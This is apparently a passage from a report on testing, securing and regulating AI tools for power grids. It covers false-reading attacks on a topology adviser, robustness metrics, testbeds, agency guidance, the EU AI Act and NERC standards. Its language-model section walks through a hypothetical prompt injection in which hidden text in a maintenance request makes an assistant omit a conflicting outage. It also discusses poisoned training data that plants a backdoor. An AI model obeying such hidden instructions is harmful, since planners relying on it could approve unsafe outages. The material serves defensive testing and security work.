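Access covers what the attacker knows as well as what they can reach. If a requirement names two substations whose readings may be false, a developer can protect the tool against errors there and neglect the rest. Writing "any two substations" instead lets the tester look for the worst pair.

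The size of the change needs a unit, because a 20% error in a voltage is enormous but a 20% error in the flow on a lightly loaded line may be trivial. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to search for a model's worst case. A tester can fix the size of the change and look for the largest difference in the result, which suits a pass-or-fail test, or look for the smallest change that produces a different result, which shows how much margin is left.

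It is hard to choose what a resilience test should measure. Kok and colleagues work on congestion forecasts, where the output under test could be the predicted load, the range of likely loads or the warning that an operator needs to act. In a preliminary comparison on five types of grid node, two forecasting models had about the same average error, but one was better at predicting the range. They also warn that scoring a model only on overloads can favour one that predicts ordinary loads badly. For a tool that recommends or takes actions, the most useful measurement is the true loading of the lines, because an attack may do a lot of harm without changing the recommendation, and a changed recommendation may be harmless.

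The time allowed for recovery should start when the grid actually goes outside its limits, which a tester can see in a simulation even if the tool doesn't detect it. If the time started when a detector raised an alarm, an undetected attack could never violate the requirement.

International standards are moving towards this kind of detail. ISO/IEC (2025), two standards bodies that write AI standards jointly, circulated draft 24029-3 on statistical tests of neural networks. Under the draft, developers must describe the type, variability and intensity of the disturbances a network should withstand, and justify the choice at the start of a project. They must also define and justify thresholds, but if they have set none by the design stage, they may choose one then, taking the network's baseline performance into account. A supplier could therefore choose a threshold it already knows the tool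 will meet, so a utility would do better to set the threshold itself. The draft is still under development, though ISO/IEC list the voting on it as closed.

### A requirement for a topology-control adviser

The example below shows what a requirement covering falsified readings might look like. It applies to a tool that recommends new connections at nine substations every five minutes, with an operator approving each change. All the numbers are illustrative, and a utility would have to derive its own from its equipment and threat model.

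| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | The attacker can falsify every reading from any two substations, knows the adviser's design and has its training data. The attacker cannot reach the control centre or the independently connected meters. |
| Size and duration | Each flow reading may be wrong by up to 20% of the line's thermal limit for up to two hours. The false readings may be consistent with one another. |
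| Permitted consequence | Even if operators accept every recommendation, no recommendation causes a line to exceed 110% of its limit or a customer to lose power. |
| Recovery | If a recommendation pushes a line above 100% of its limit, the flow is back within the limit in 15 minutes, even if the false readings continue. |
| Evidence | The adviser completes 1,000 independent simulated days with random faults without a breach. Ten attackers, each trained against the finished system, cause no breach in 1,000 fresh days each. In a simulator trial, operators reject at least nine in ten harmful recommendations. |

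These numbers set a minimum margin for the filter. Suppose a line's limit is 100 megawatts, so a reading can be wrong by 20 megawatts. By the calculation in the previous section, a filter with a margin of m megawatts can let the true flow rise to 100 − m + 20 megawatts. To keep the flow at or below 110 megawatts, the margin has to be at least 10 megawatts.

The margin alone doesn't satisfy the recovery clause. With the true flow at 110 and the false reading at 90, nothing prompts the adviser or the operator to act, and the overload could last as long as the attack. The utility therefore needs another source of information about that line, such as an independently connected meter. A developer who learns of this need after finishing the tool may have to wait for someone to install the meter.

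The consequence clause assumes that operators accept everything, so the tool can't pass by relying on a person to catch its mistakes. The operator trial is still worthwhile because a real attacker may have more access than the requirement allows for, and the operator may then be the only check left.

The clause also covers only harm that a recommendation causes. False readings can hide an overload that the adviser did not cause and that the operator would have missed without the adviser. To separate the two cases, a tester can run each attack twice, once with the adviser and once with the utility's ordinary procedure, and compare the true flows.

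This requirement does not cover an attacker who cuts lines or poisons the training data. Each of those attacks needs its own requirement with different limits, because a limit of 20% on false readings has no meaning for a line that is out of service.

### Stability and reachability

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the published standard in the same series, covers formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof described in an earlier section. It defines several properties that a developer might try to prove, two of which are particularly useful for grid tools.

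Stability is the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. A developer can ask whether the variation stays under a given threshold, or how large a range of inputs the network can cover before its output changes. Reachability concerns whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in its environment. For the adviser, the two properties could take these forms:

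stability: π(s + δ) = π(s) for every permitted change δ

reachability: no permitted sequence δ₁, δ₂, … leads the grid into the set U

Here π(s) is the recommendation for readings s, and U contains every state in which a line exceeds 110% of its limit.

Stability is easier to check than reachability, but it is a poor substitute for safety. Two ways of connecting a substation may be almost equally good, so a tiny error that switches the adviser from one to the other breaks stability without harming anyone. An adviser that always recommended doing nothing would be perfectly stable but useless. Reachability is much closer to what a utility wants to know, because it concerns the condition of the grid. It is harder to prove or test because the analysis has to include the grid's physics and the effects of one action on the next.

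Both properties hold only over a stated domain, the set of inputs for which the developer intends the network. The standard requires this domain to have clearly defined attributes, which for the adviser might include total demand, wind output and the number of lines out of service. A tool tested with at most one line out has no test results for two, so it needs a rule for what happens when a second line fails.

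A formal check can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Verifiers often run out of time on large networks, so contracts should specify how to treat an inconclusive result. Otherwise, a supplier could present it as evidence that there is no problem.

### Measuring robustness and recovery

Tjhay and colleagues developed the most direct test of this kind for topology control. They simulated a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op and ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days.

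Researchers tested reinforcement-learning control with "perturbation agents", programs that alter the readings the controller receives but leave the grid itself unchanged. Any loss of performance therefore comes from the controller acting on false readings. One agent introduced random faults, another used gradient attacks, and a third learned by reinforcement learning which false readings to supply. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attacker cut lines and the readings stayed accurate.

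The framework measures robustness by how much the disturbance changes the controller's behaviour and reduces its reward. It measures resilience by how the controller recovers after its performance has dropped. Simple versions of these measures compare two runs that start from the same conditions. If r(t) is the reward at step t without the attack and r′(t) is the reward with it, then

share of reward kept = Σ r′(t) / Σ r(t)

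reward lost = Σ [ r(t) − r′(t) ]

Recovery time is the number of steps between the start of the drop and the return to, say, 95% of normal.

None of these numbers is enough on its own. Suppose the normal reward is 100 a step. One controller's reward falls to 40 for three steps (15 minutes), and another's falls to 90 for 18 steps (an hour and a half). Both lose 180 in total, but the first, deeper failure could black out part of a grid, while the second might only waste some energy. Harm can also go unnoticed in the reward, because an average over all the lines can look good even when one is badly overloaded, so the requirement above uses line loading.

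In Tjhay and colleagues' tests, reward and survival mostly stayed above 90% under random faults and gradient attacks, but they fell below 30% under the learned attacker. As with the cut lines in Pan and colleagues' experiment, a test with random faults alone would have missed this weakness.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the learned attacker could set readings to zero or to very large values. It may have done more damage because it had learned when and where to attack, or only because it could change the readings by more. Simple checks might catch many of these false readings. Software can reject a flow larger than the line could physically carry. A zero is harder to reject because it is the correct reading for a disconnected line, but software could compare it with the reported position of the breaker.

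The result of less than 30% may therefore exaggerate the danger to a controller protected by ordinary data checks. A better test would train a new attacker against the controller and the checks together. That attacker would probably learn to avoid impossible values and might still do considerable damage.

The good result under gradient attacks also calls for some caution, because similar attacks that made small changes to the readings caused severe losses in the 2021 experiments on generator and battery controllers. The grids, controllers and attacks all differed, so neither result shows how a new tool would perform.

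Tjhay and colleagues left the pass thresholds to future work. That is reasonable for a paper about measurement, since the right threshold depends on the grid, but it means a supplier can't yet claim to have passed their test.

Their approach has since become part of a larger protocol. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a European Commission summary of the AI4REALNET project, describes an evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for electricity, railways and air traffic. The framework includes perturbation agents that simulate cyberattacks and failures, measures of recovery, and ways to assess operators' workload and trust. A utility would still have to select the few indicators that can block deployment, because a supplier could nearly always find some good scores among the 62.

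### What a thousand successful runs prove

Suppose a tool has an unknown probability p of failing in any one test run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a tool completes 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound p on its failure rate is about 0.003, or 0.3%. A tool that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run. For a large number of runs n, p is roughly 3/n.

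| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if a tool passed all 35 episodes, the number that Tjhay and colleagues used, its failure rate could still be 8%. If each episode is one day, even a rate of 0.3% means about one failure a year. A utility that could tolerate only one failure in 30 years would need about 30,000 days of testing without a failure.

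The runs also have to be independent. A developer might create 1,000 test days by making small changes to 50 days of real weather and demand. If the tool passes on one version of a day, it will probably pass on the other 19, so the 1,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 50 independent ones. The upper bound would then be closer to 6% than 0.3%.

Fixing a fault and running the same tests again causes a similar problem. After a few rounds, the developer has effectively trained the tool on the test days, and passing on those days is weak evidence that it will pass on new ones. The final count has to come from days that nobody used to improve the tool.

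Above all, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose one in a million sets of false readings makes the adviser overload a line. A test of a thousand random sets would have about a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one, so the tool would almost certainly pass. An attacker who found a harmful set could use it every time. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, makes the same point about certification, that an adversary can look for the conditions the tests left out.

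The requirement for the adviser therefore includes ten attackers trained against the finished system, including the filter, the detector and the data checks, because a real attacker has to get past all of them. Several attackers are necessary because reinforcement learning can give very different results from different random starting points, and a single attacker may have learned badly. The tester should also try each attack method on an undefended version of the tool. If the attack does no harm there either, its failure against the defended version is not evidence that the defences work.

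The test should still include attacks that take less effort to run, because the most damaging method can change with the task, as the event classification experiments showed. The draft of 24029-3 also requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. For the adviser, an obvious combination is false readings during a real line outage, when the grid has less spare capacity.

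If one trained attacker causes no breach in 1,000 fresh days, the 0.3% bound applies to that attacker in similar conditions. It doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method or more time. The report of an adaptive test should therefore state how much computing the attackers used and how often they could query the tool. Another laboratory can then check a limited claim such as "no successful attack after ten million simulated steps".

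### Testbeds for grid models

Few utilities have the staff to build such attacks, and suppliers haven't had an agreed method to follow. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that many suppliers at a 2025 workshop at Idaho National Laboratory acknowledged that they lacked a systematic way to evaluate the risks of AI tools. The laboratory responded with a voluntary programme in which working groups will develop test procedures. In 2026, Al-Refai and colleagues still listed the lack of standard evaluation as a gap in power systems and the three other fields they surveyed.

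In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, a shared service for testing models used in energy operations, planning or grid management. Utilities, suppliers and researchers can upload models and run a range of attacks on them. The results indicate how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, whether it might reveal sensitive data, and how it performs during a failure or compromise. Users can also compare models under the same attacks and measure the difference.

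A common set of attacks would be much better than each supplier choosing its own. Suppliers could tune their models to those attacks, though, so a high score would show resistance to the testbed's attacks but not necessarily to new ones. Scores for the model alone would also leave out the filter, the fallback and the operators, unless the user tested those as well.

The department does not appear to have published any results from Mjölnir, so the testbed isn't yet evidence of how resilient current grid tools are. There is also no public example of a utility rejecting or changing a tool because of the testbed.

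In July 2026 the department added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and for agents that use them to carry out tasks. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can vary one component at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure its effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. This second method would be useful for other grid tools. A tester could falsify readings at one substation, then two, then three, and report the number at which the adviser first causes an overload. A utility would learn more from that number than from a pass at two substations. The announcement gives no test results.

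Most tests examine one model at a time, although grid software often passes one model's output to another. A forecasting model might meet a limit of 2% error under attack, and an adviser might pass all its tests when given accurate forecasts. Neither result shows that the adviser is safe when the forecast is 2% wrong. In the restoration study by Chao and colleagues, an error of less than 1% made a plan fail.

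The University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes a planned project at the university that is meant to address this. Its toolkit would look for weaknesses in whole workflows of connected models and defend against them. The computer scientist Qinghua Li leads the project, with Brookhaven National Laboratory and Southern Methodist University as partners. The Department of Energy selected it for $750,000 in funding, but the formal award was still pending in August 2026, so there are no results yet.

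Until such tools exist, a utility can write its requirement for the whole chain of models. The test would assume that an attacker can falsify the weather data that enters the forecast, and it would measure the resulting flows on the lines. The developers can then decide how much error each model may pass on.

### From simulation to the control room

Nearly all the published evidence on attacks and defences comes from simulation, where failures do no damage and a computer can simulate thousands of days of grid operation overnight. Kok and colleagues warn that simulated data are usually a simplified version of real data, so a method may do much worse in practice. A sensible test programme therefore starts in simulation and moves towards the real grid in stages, giving the tool no authority until it has passed the earlier stages.

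After simulation, the developer can replay recorded data from the utility's own grid, with falsified readings added. Real records contain missing values, badly calibrated meters and odd patterns of demand that a simulator may leave out. They also don't show overloads that operators prevented. Kok and colleagues point out that a forecasting model trained on such records might never predict an overload, and a test on the same records wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone has to estimate what the flows would have been if the operators hadn't acted.

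Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real devices, such as relays and communications equipment, to a simulated grid that runs in real time. It shows whether an attacker could deliver the false readings, and whether the fallback takes over quickly enough when messages arrive late or out of order. It can also reveal changes in the model, because moving a neural network to different hardware can alter its numerical precision. The draft of 24029-3 recommends that developers check that the network still meets its thresholds after such a move.

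Hardware tests run in real time, so a thousand attacks lasting an hour each would take about six weeks of continuous running, and a thousand lasting a day each would take almost three years. These tests therefore can't supply the large numbers in the table above. They are better used on the worst attacks from the simulations, and on failures of timing and communication that a simulation can't reproduce.

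This is also a good stage for red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try any route they can find. NLR, the US national laboratory formerly called NREL, has a cyber range that links simulated grids to real devices and isolates the tests from working systems. Red teams there have looked for weaknesses in AI models meant to detect attacks on groups of small energy resources. A red team may find that the threat model is wrong, for example because a maintenance connection gives access to five substations when the model assumed two. But red-teaming doesn't give a failure rate, because the specialists choose their attacks and don't repeat each one many times.

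Some facilities allow testing outside simulated grids. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, and Huffman reports that researchers can use it to test controls that include AI. In Europe, *Building smarter grids with AI* describes testing and experimentation facilities where suppliers can try AI software and hardware in real-world environments, including a Portuguese site with services for electricity networks.

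The tool can then run in what is often called shadow mode, where it receives live data but controls nothing and sends its recommendations only to the test team. The team can count false alarms, measure how often the tool meets conditions it was not tested for, and compare its advice with what the operators did. The team can also give a second copy of the tool a falsified version of the live data, to test attacks under current conditions without risk to the grid.

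Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the advice, so the team still needs a simulator to estimate the effect. Six months without an incident is also very weak evidence that the adviser can withstand attacks, because there may not have been any. The adviser would next go to a small group of operators, who could still use the conventional procedure and would be given some deliberately bad recommendations in training sessions. Letting the adviser act on its own would need a new requirement and a new set of tests.

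Testing has to continue once the tool is in service. The draft of 24029-3 calls for testing the tool regularly on newly collected data against the original thresholds, and more often where the risk is higher. If a neural network keeps learning, the developer has to test each update on both old and new data. For the topology adviser, the utility should also repeat the adaptive attacks after retraining, after a major change to the grid, and whenever researchers publish an attack that the earlier tests didn't include.

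## What must vendors and utilities do, and what do the rules demand?

A tool can pass all its tests and still be unsafe a year later. The supplier may have updated the model, an engineer may have opened a remote connection, or the operators may have forgotten how to work without the tool. Preventing this takes routine work by several organisations, and only some of that work is compulsory.

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in all kinds of critical infrastructure.

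The guidance is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty. A utility that ignores it breaks no rule unless a law or contract separately requires what it recommends.

### Who does the work, and what record they keep

The agencies advise owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier, the integrator and any company that manages the system for them, but leave the division of work to the parties. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen when nobody settles who does what. At a workshop with people from energy and four other sectors, one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another.

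The table shows one workable way to divide duties between vendors and utilities. It follows the agencies' advice where they give it, and adds signed model files and a plan for retiring the tool.

| Stage | Work | Responsible | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use AI | Compare the tool with an established method | Utility's operations managers | The comparison and the reasons for the choice |
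| Threat modelling | List what an attacker could reach and change | Utility's security and control-room staff | A dated threat model |
| Training data | Record sources and restrict changes | Whoever trains the model | Data inventory and access log |
| Model provenance | Trace the model's parts and sign the finished file | Vendor | Component list, training record, signature |
| Contract | Fix duties on disclosure, data and support | Utility's buyers and the vendor | Signed terms |
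| Deployment | Separate the tool from the control network and try the fallback | Integrator and utility | Network diagram and test results |
| Logging | Record inputs, outputs and operators' responses | Utility | Logs that the tool can't alter |
| Retraining | Repeat the tests before release | Whoever trains the model, with the utility's approval | Results for every version |
| Incident response | Isolate the tool and run without it | Control room and security staff, with the vendor | Records of drills and incidents |
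| Retirement | Close accounts and delete data | Utility and vendor | Proof of deletion, final model and logs |

### Decisions before the purchase

The agencies want owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet their needs. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarises the advice as adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

CISA and its partners illustrate this with a fictional tool that predicts failures in an industrial generator. The tool must give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth to collect its data. Staff could test all of these requirements, but they couldn't test the requirement that false alarms be "rare", because it has no number.

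The example also sets no minimum performance for the tool when someone falsifies its data. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the opposite error, in which the tool reports a failing generator as healthy. A utility that used the example as a template would need to add a requirement for that case.

For threat modelling, the agencies recommend ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of known techniques for attacking AI systems. Staff can use it to identify attacks they hadn't considered, but they have to find out for themselves which substations on their grid share a gateway or which contractor still has a password.

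### Training data and the model's origin

Utilities should know where their training data is stored, who can change it and how vendors get access to it. Attackers can tamper with the data, but they can also steal it. An attacker with a copy of the data can train a substitute model to practise on, as Song and colleagues did, or learn how to make false readings look consistent. CISA and its partners warn that gathering operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

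Deleting the archive later may not remove the information, because a model can retain traces of its training data. The agencies therefore suggest a written policy on what vendors may do with operational data, covering where it is stored, how it is transmitted and whether vendors may train models on it.

A digital signature lets a utility detect tampering with the finished model. The vendor calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, the utility's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. The check fails if the file has changed. The software should repeat the check whenever the tool starts, since an intruder might edit the file after installation.

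A valid signature shows only that the vendor signed this file. If the vendor trained the model on data poisoned to plant a backdoor, the signature will still be valid.

The agencies also tell buyers to request a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a common software library, a utility can search these lists to see which of its tools use that library. CISA says the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, though a G7 paper discusses additions. A list of only software components may not identify the training data or the pre-trained model the vendor started with, so the utility should ask for those too.

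### What to put in the contract

Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, and some of it needs an internet connection to work. A utility might therefore acquire a learned model without deciding to. The agencies advise buyers to negotiate terms that make vendors disclose AI features in detail, where the models run, and whether the product can work on the utility's premises without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

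They also want vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes further than ordinary vulnerability reporting, because a model that recommends overloading a line under unusual conditions may have no software flaw to report.

The contract should let the operator turn AI features on and off. This matters most when an update adds a feature or gives an existing one more authority, for example by letting an advisory tool carry out its own recommendations. The utility should be able to refuse that change and still receive security fixes. The utility should also test the product with the AI turned off, because being able to turn it off is of little use if the rest of the product stops working.

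Small utilities may struggle to obtain such terms. Crichton and colleagues found large differences in resources between operators and suggested that they help one another, including by sharing the work of vetting products. Small utilities could also agree on standard contract wording, which would give each a stronger position than negotiating alone.

### Keeping the tool out of the control network

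The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into it. For a forecasting tool, this could work as follows:

1. A server inside the control network selects the readings the tool needs.
2. It sends them over a one-way link to a separate storage area, which records every transfer.
3. The tool reads the data there and makes its forecast.
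4. Staff see the forecast on a screen outside the control network.

With this design, an intruder who takes over the tool has no open path back to the switches. But the design doesn't protect the tool from false data, because the link delivers false readings as reliably as true ones.

It also suits forecasts and advice better than control, because a tool that acts on the grid has to send commands inward. That return path should accept only a short list of commands and pass them through a safety filter.

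CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The advice is not a ban. It suits a tool that recommends changes to grid topology, but an inverter controller responds in milliseconds, so a person can only set its permitted range beforehand.

### Deciding when to switch the AI off

The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when outputs fall below a standard of performance or safety. They don't suggest values. For the topology adviser in the previous section, a utility might switch to its ordinary procedure if any of these occurred:

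- an independent meter differs from the reported flow by more than 10% of the line's limit
- the safety filter rejects three recommendations within an hour
- readings from any substation are missing for five minutes
- more lines are out of service than the tests covered

The numbers are illustrative. The first condition is essential, because false readings that agree with one another might trigger none of the other three.

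After a switch, staff need to find out what went wrong. The agencies recommend recording the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. The log should also include the model version and the operator's response. The inputs are small enough to keep. A tool that reads 5,000 values every five minutes collects 1.44 million a day, or about 12 megabytes at eight bytes each.

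### Retraining, incidents and retirement

The agencies advise owners to keep refining models with new operational data and to guard against data poisoning. These aims partly conflict, because every update gives an attacker another chance to get false records into the training set. A utility can reduce the risk by quarantining new data until it has checked them, then comparing the retrained model with the old one before release.

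It should also keep old versions of the model. If staff discover that an attacker has been altering data for six weeks, they need a model from before that period. They also have to remove the false records from the archive, or retraining will bring the problem back. How long to keep each version depends on how long an attack might go unnoticed.

Incident plans should cover attacks on the AI and ordinary failures, and explain how to bypass or replace the system. During an incident, the control room would switch to the fallback before anybody knows the cause. Security staff would then preserve the model, its inputs and the logs, and contact the vendor. A vendor that reinstalled the software straight away could destroy the evidence.

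CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate voltage readings, and keeping up their manual operation skills. When one utility has an incident, others would benefit from hearing about it, but Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that AI had no equivalent of the established channels for sharing cybersecurity information. It also wasn't clear what counted as an AI incident. CISA has since published a playbook for voluntary sharing.

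The life cycle in the joint guidance ends with operation and maintenance, but retiring a tool also takes work. The utility has to close the vendor's accounts and connections, and find any other software that still reads the tool's output. The vendor should delete the operational data and say which other models it trained on them. The utility should keep a copy of the final model and its logs, in case somebody later discovers a backdoor in the same vendor's products.

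### Language-model assistants

A language-model assistant answers questions, summarises documents or drafts plans. An agent built on such a model can also use other software to carry out a task. CISA and its partners place language models mostly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from operations, and predictive models closer to the equipment. Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology in the reports they examined in 2024. California ISO's pilot for handling maintenance requests, described in the first section, shows how a language model used in an office could still affect grid operation.

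Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. An assistant typically receives its own instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, and it has no dependable way to tell commands from material it should only read. A hypothetical attack on a maintenance assistant could work like this:

1. A contractor's request to take a line out of service contains hidden text telling the assistant to leave out any conflict with other work.
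2. The assistant reads the request along with others for the same week.
3. Its summary omits a second line that will be out of service on the same day.
4. The planner relies on the summary and approves both outages, which leaves the area without a spare route for power.

All the grid measurements in this example are true, so bad-data detection has nothing to find. The conventional outage study would probably reveal the conflict, if the planner still runs it.

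Malicious instructions can also arrive in a tool's output, such as an equipment log or a message from a weather service. The log-searching model that Shi and colleagues tested may be vulnerable to this, because an intruder might be able to write to the logs it reads. They require the model to cite log entries for each alert, which helps people check what it reports but can't reveal an attack it leaves out.

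An agent is riskier because it may act on the injected instruction. If it can only read data, it can leak information or mislead its user. If it can also edit the grid's switching schedule, an instruction injected through a document could change it.

CISA and its partners recommend monitoring prompts for data leaks and inspecting outputs. Restricting the model's access is a stronger protection because it still works if the model follows an attacker's instruction. The maintenance assistant could have read-only access, and ordinary software could check the power lines and dates in its summary against the outage database.

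Testing is harder than for a fixed forecast because developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a hidden instruction works one time in 20. A tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who gets it into 50 documents has a 92% chance that it works at least once. A utility should therefore repeat each attack many times, which a testbed such as Stormbreaker could make easier.

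The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible but false information. For example, if AI were deciding whether to re-energise a line where a crew has been working, a plausible but wrong answer could kill someone.

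A commentator at Energy Central, an industry website, goes further, arguing that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. This objection applies to some extent to any large neural network, but it is more serious for a language model because the model accepts almost any text, so testers can't define a narrow range of inputs. Confining language-model assistants to reading and drafting seems sensible on present evidence.

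### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on this subject, but its duties for grid tools do not apply until 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The duties cover "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III of the Act include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply.

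The most relevant duties are in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. A high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved with a backup or fail-safe plan. It must also resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

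This is a legal requirement for adversarial resilience, but it isn't yet testable. Article 15 doesn't specify how many false readings a tool must withstand or how far a line may exceed its limit. Harmonised standards should supply more detail, and a developer that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. The rest were still in development after two missed deadlines.

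If a product falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that act, it will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Its developer would still have to meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. Developers must also monitor their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue a template for the monitoring plan, which would be three months before the duties begin.

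The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools or components to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. Breaches can lead to fines. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, so a developer that builds on an open-source forecasting model may have no supplier who is obliged to explain how the model works.

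Tools in service before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A controller that a private utility installs in 2027 could run for years without meeting Article 15. The provision doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

### Which grid tools will count as high-risk?

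Whether a tool is high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the tool must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU law. The table gives some of the draft's electricity examples.

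| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that an operator checks, to enrich decision-making | No |
| Warnings of coming outages | No |
| Demand forecasting | No |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance | No |
| Monitoring of the grid's communication networks for cyberattacks only | No |

The first two tools are hard to tell apart, and a vendor might be able to choose the outcome through its description of the tool's purpose. The draft also states that human involvement can't change whether a tool's purpose falls within the listed uses, yet it excludes the second tool partly because an operator checks its output.

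The draft's reasoning on outage warnings is also incomplete. It argues that a wrong warning doesn't itself create an outage, but operators might respond to a false warning by switching load unnecessarily, and an attacker who suppressed a true one could leave them unprepared. For imbalance forecasts, the draft accepts that errors can affect grid stability but finds no direct link to harm.

The July amendment may bring more tools into the class than the May draft suggests. It excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, but it counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that switches lines to save money could arguably fall under the second rule, since a serious mistake might black out a hospital. It is less clear whether that rule covers a tool that only advises, because an operator decides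 what to do.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) won't settle how a tool is classified alone, since it states that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A utility that wants Article 15's protections can avoid the uncertainty by requiring them in its contracts, however the tool is classified.

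### What NERC's standards cover

In North America, the binding rules are the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which set security requirements for the bulk grid. Whether they apply to a system depends on what it can do to the grid, not on whether it uses AI. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that the test is whether a system could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A controller that opens breakers would clearly qualify, a day-ahead demand forecast probably wouldn't, and a tool that advises operators might, depending on how quickly they act on its advice.

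Utilities have to ignore redundancy when they apply this test, but the European Commission's draft counts a backup system as a reason not to treat a tool as a safety component. A good fallback might therefore take a tool out of the high-risk class, and Article 15 would then no longer require anyone to maintain the fallback.

Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* describes three recent changes to the standards:

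- CIP-003-9 extends security management for lower-impact systems, including vendors' remote access. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from a regional body that oversees compliance, confirms that it took effect on 1 April 2026.
- CIP-012-2 strengthens the protection of real-time data travelling between control centres, from July 2026.
- CIP-015-1 requires monitoring inside networks, to detect intruders who have already passed the outer defences. Utilities have until September 2030 to comply fully.

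These three rules make it harder for an attacker to reach a learned tool, but none limits what the tool may do once its inputs are false. Protecting data between control centres doesn't help if someone has already falsified a reading at the substation, and network monitoring may miss the change, as Hoque and colleagues' traffic-based detector usually did.

One piece of the voluntary guidance overlaps with NERC's rules. In a 2023 column giving his personal views, *Artificial Intelligence and CIP*, Folkerth wrote that control networks should have no access to outside AI services and that compliance with another standard, CIP-005, should already prevent such access. He also recommended blocking these services on business computers inside control centres, where staff might accidentally paste in confidential information.

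Smaller installations are a known weakness. In its January 2026 roadmap, quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC warns that a growing share of operational technology "resides outside medium- and high-impact CIP standards coverage". This includes newly registered plants that connect through inverters, such as solar farms and batteries. Georgoulis adds in *CIP Roadmap* that the grid increasingly depends on such systems. They also supply readings to learned tools, so an attacker could distort even a well-protected tool's forecast of battery charge by falsifying data at poorly protected batteries.

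The standards may change to accommodate AI that runs outside a utility's own buildings. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series", a parallel and more flexible set of standards for cloud and third-party systems. NERC was still exploring the idea in April 2026.

### ETSI's requirements and AI-FORTS

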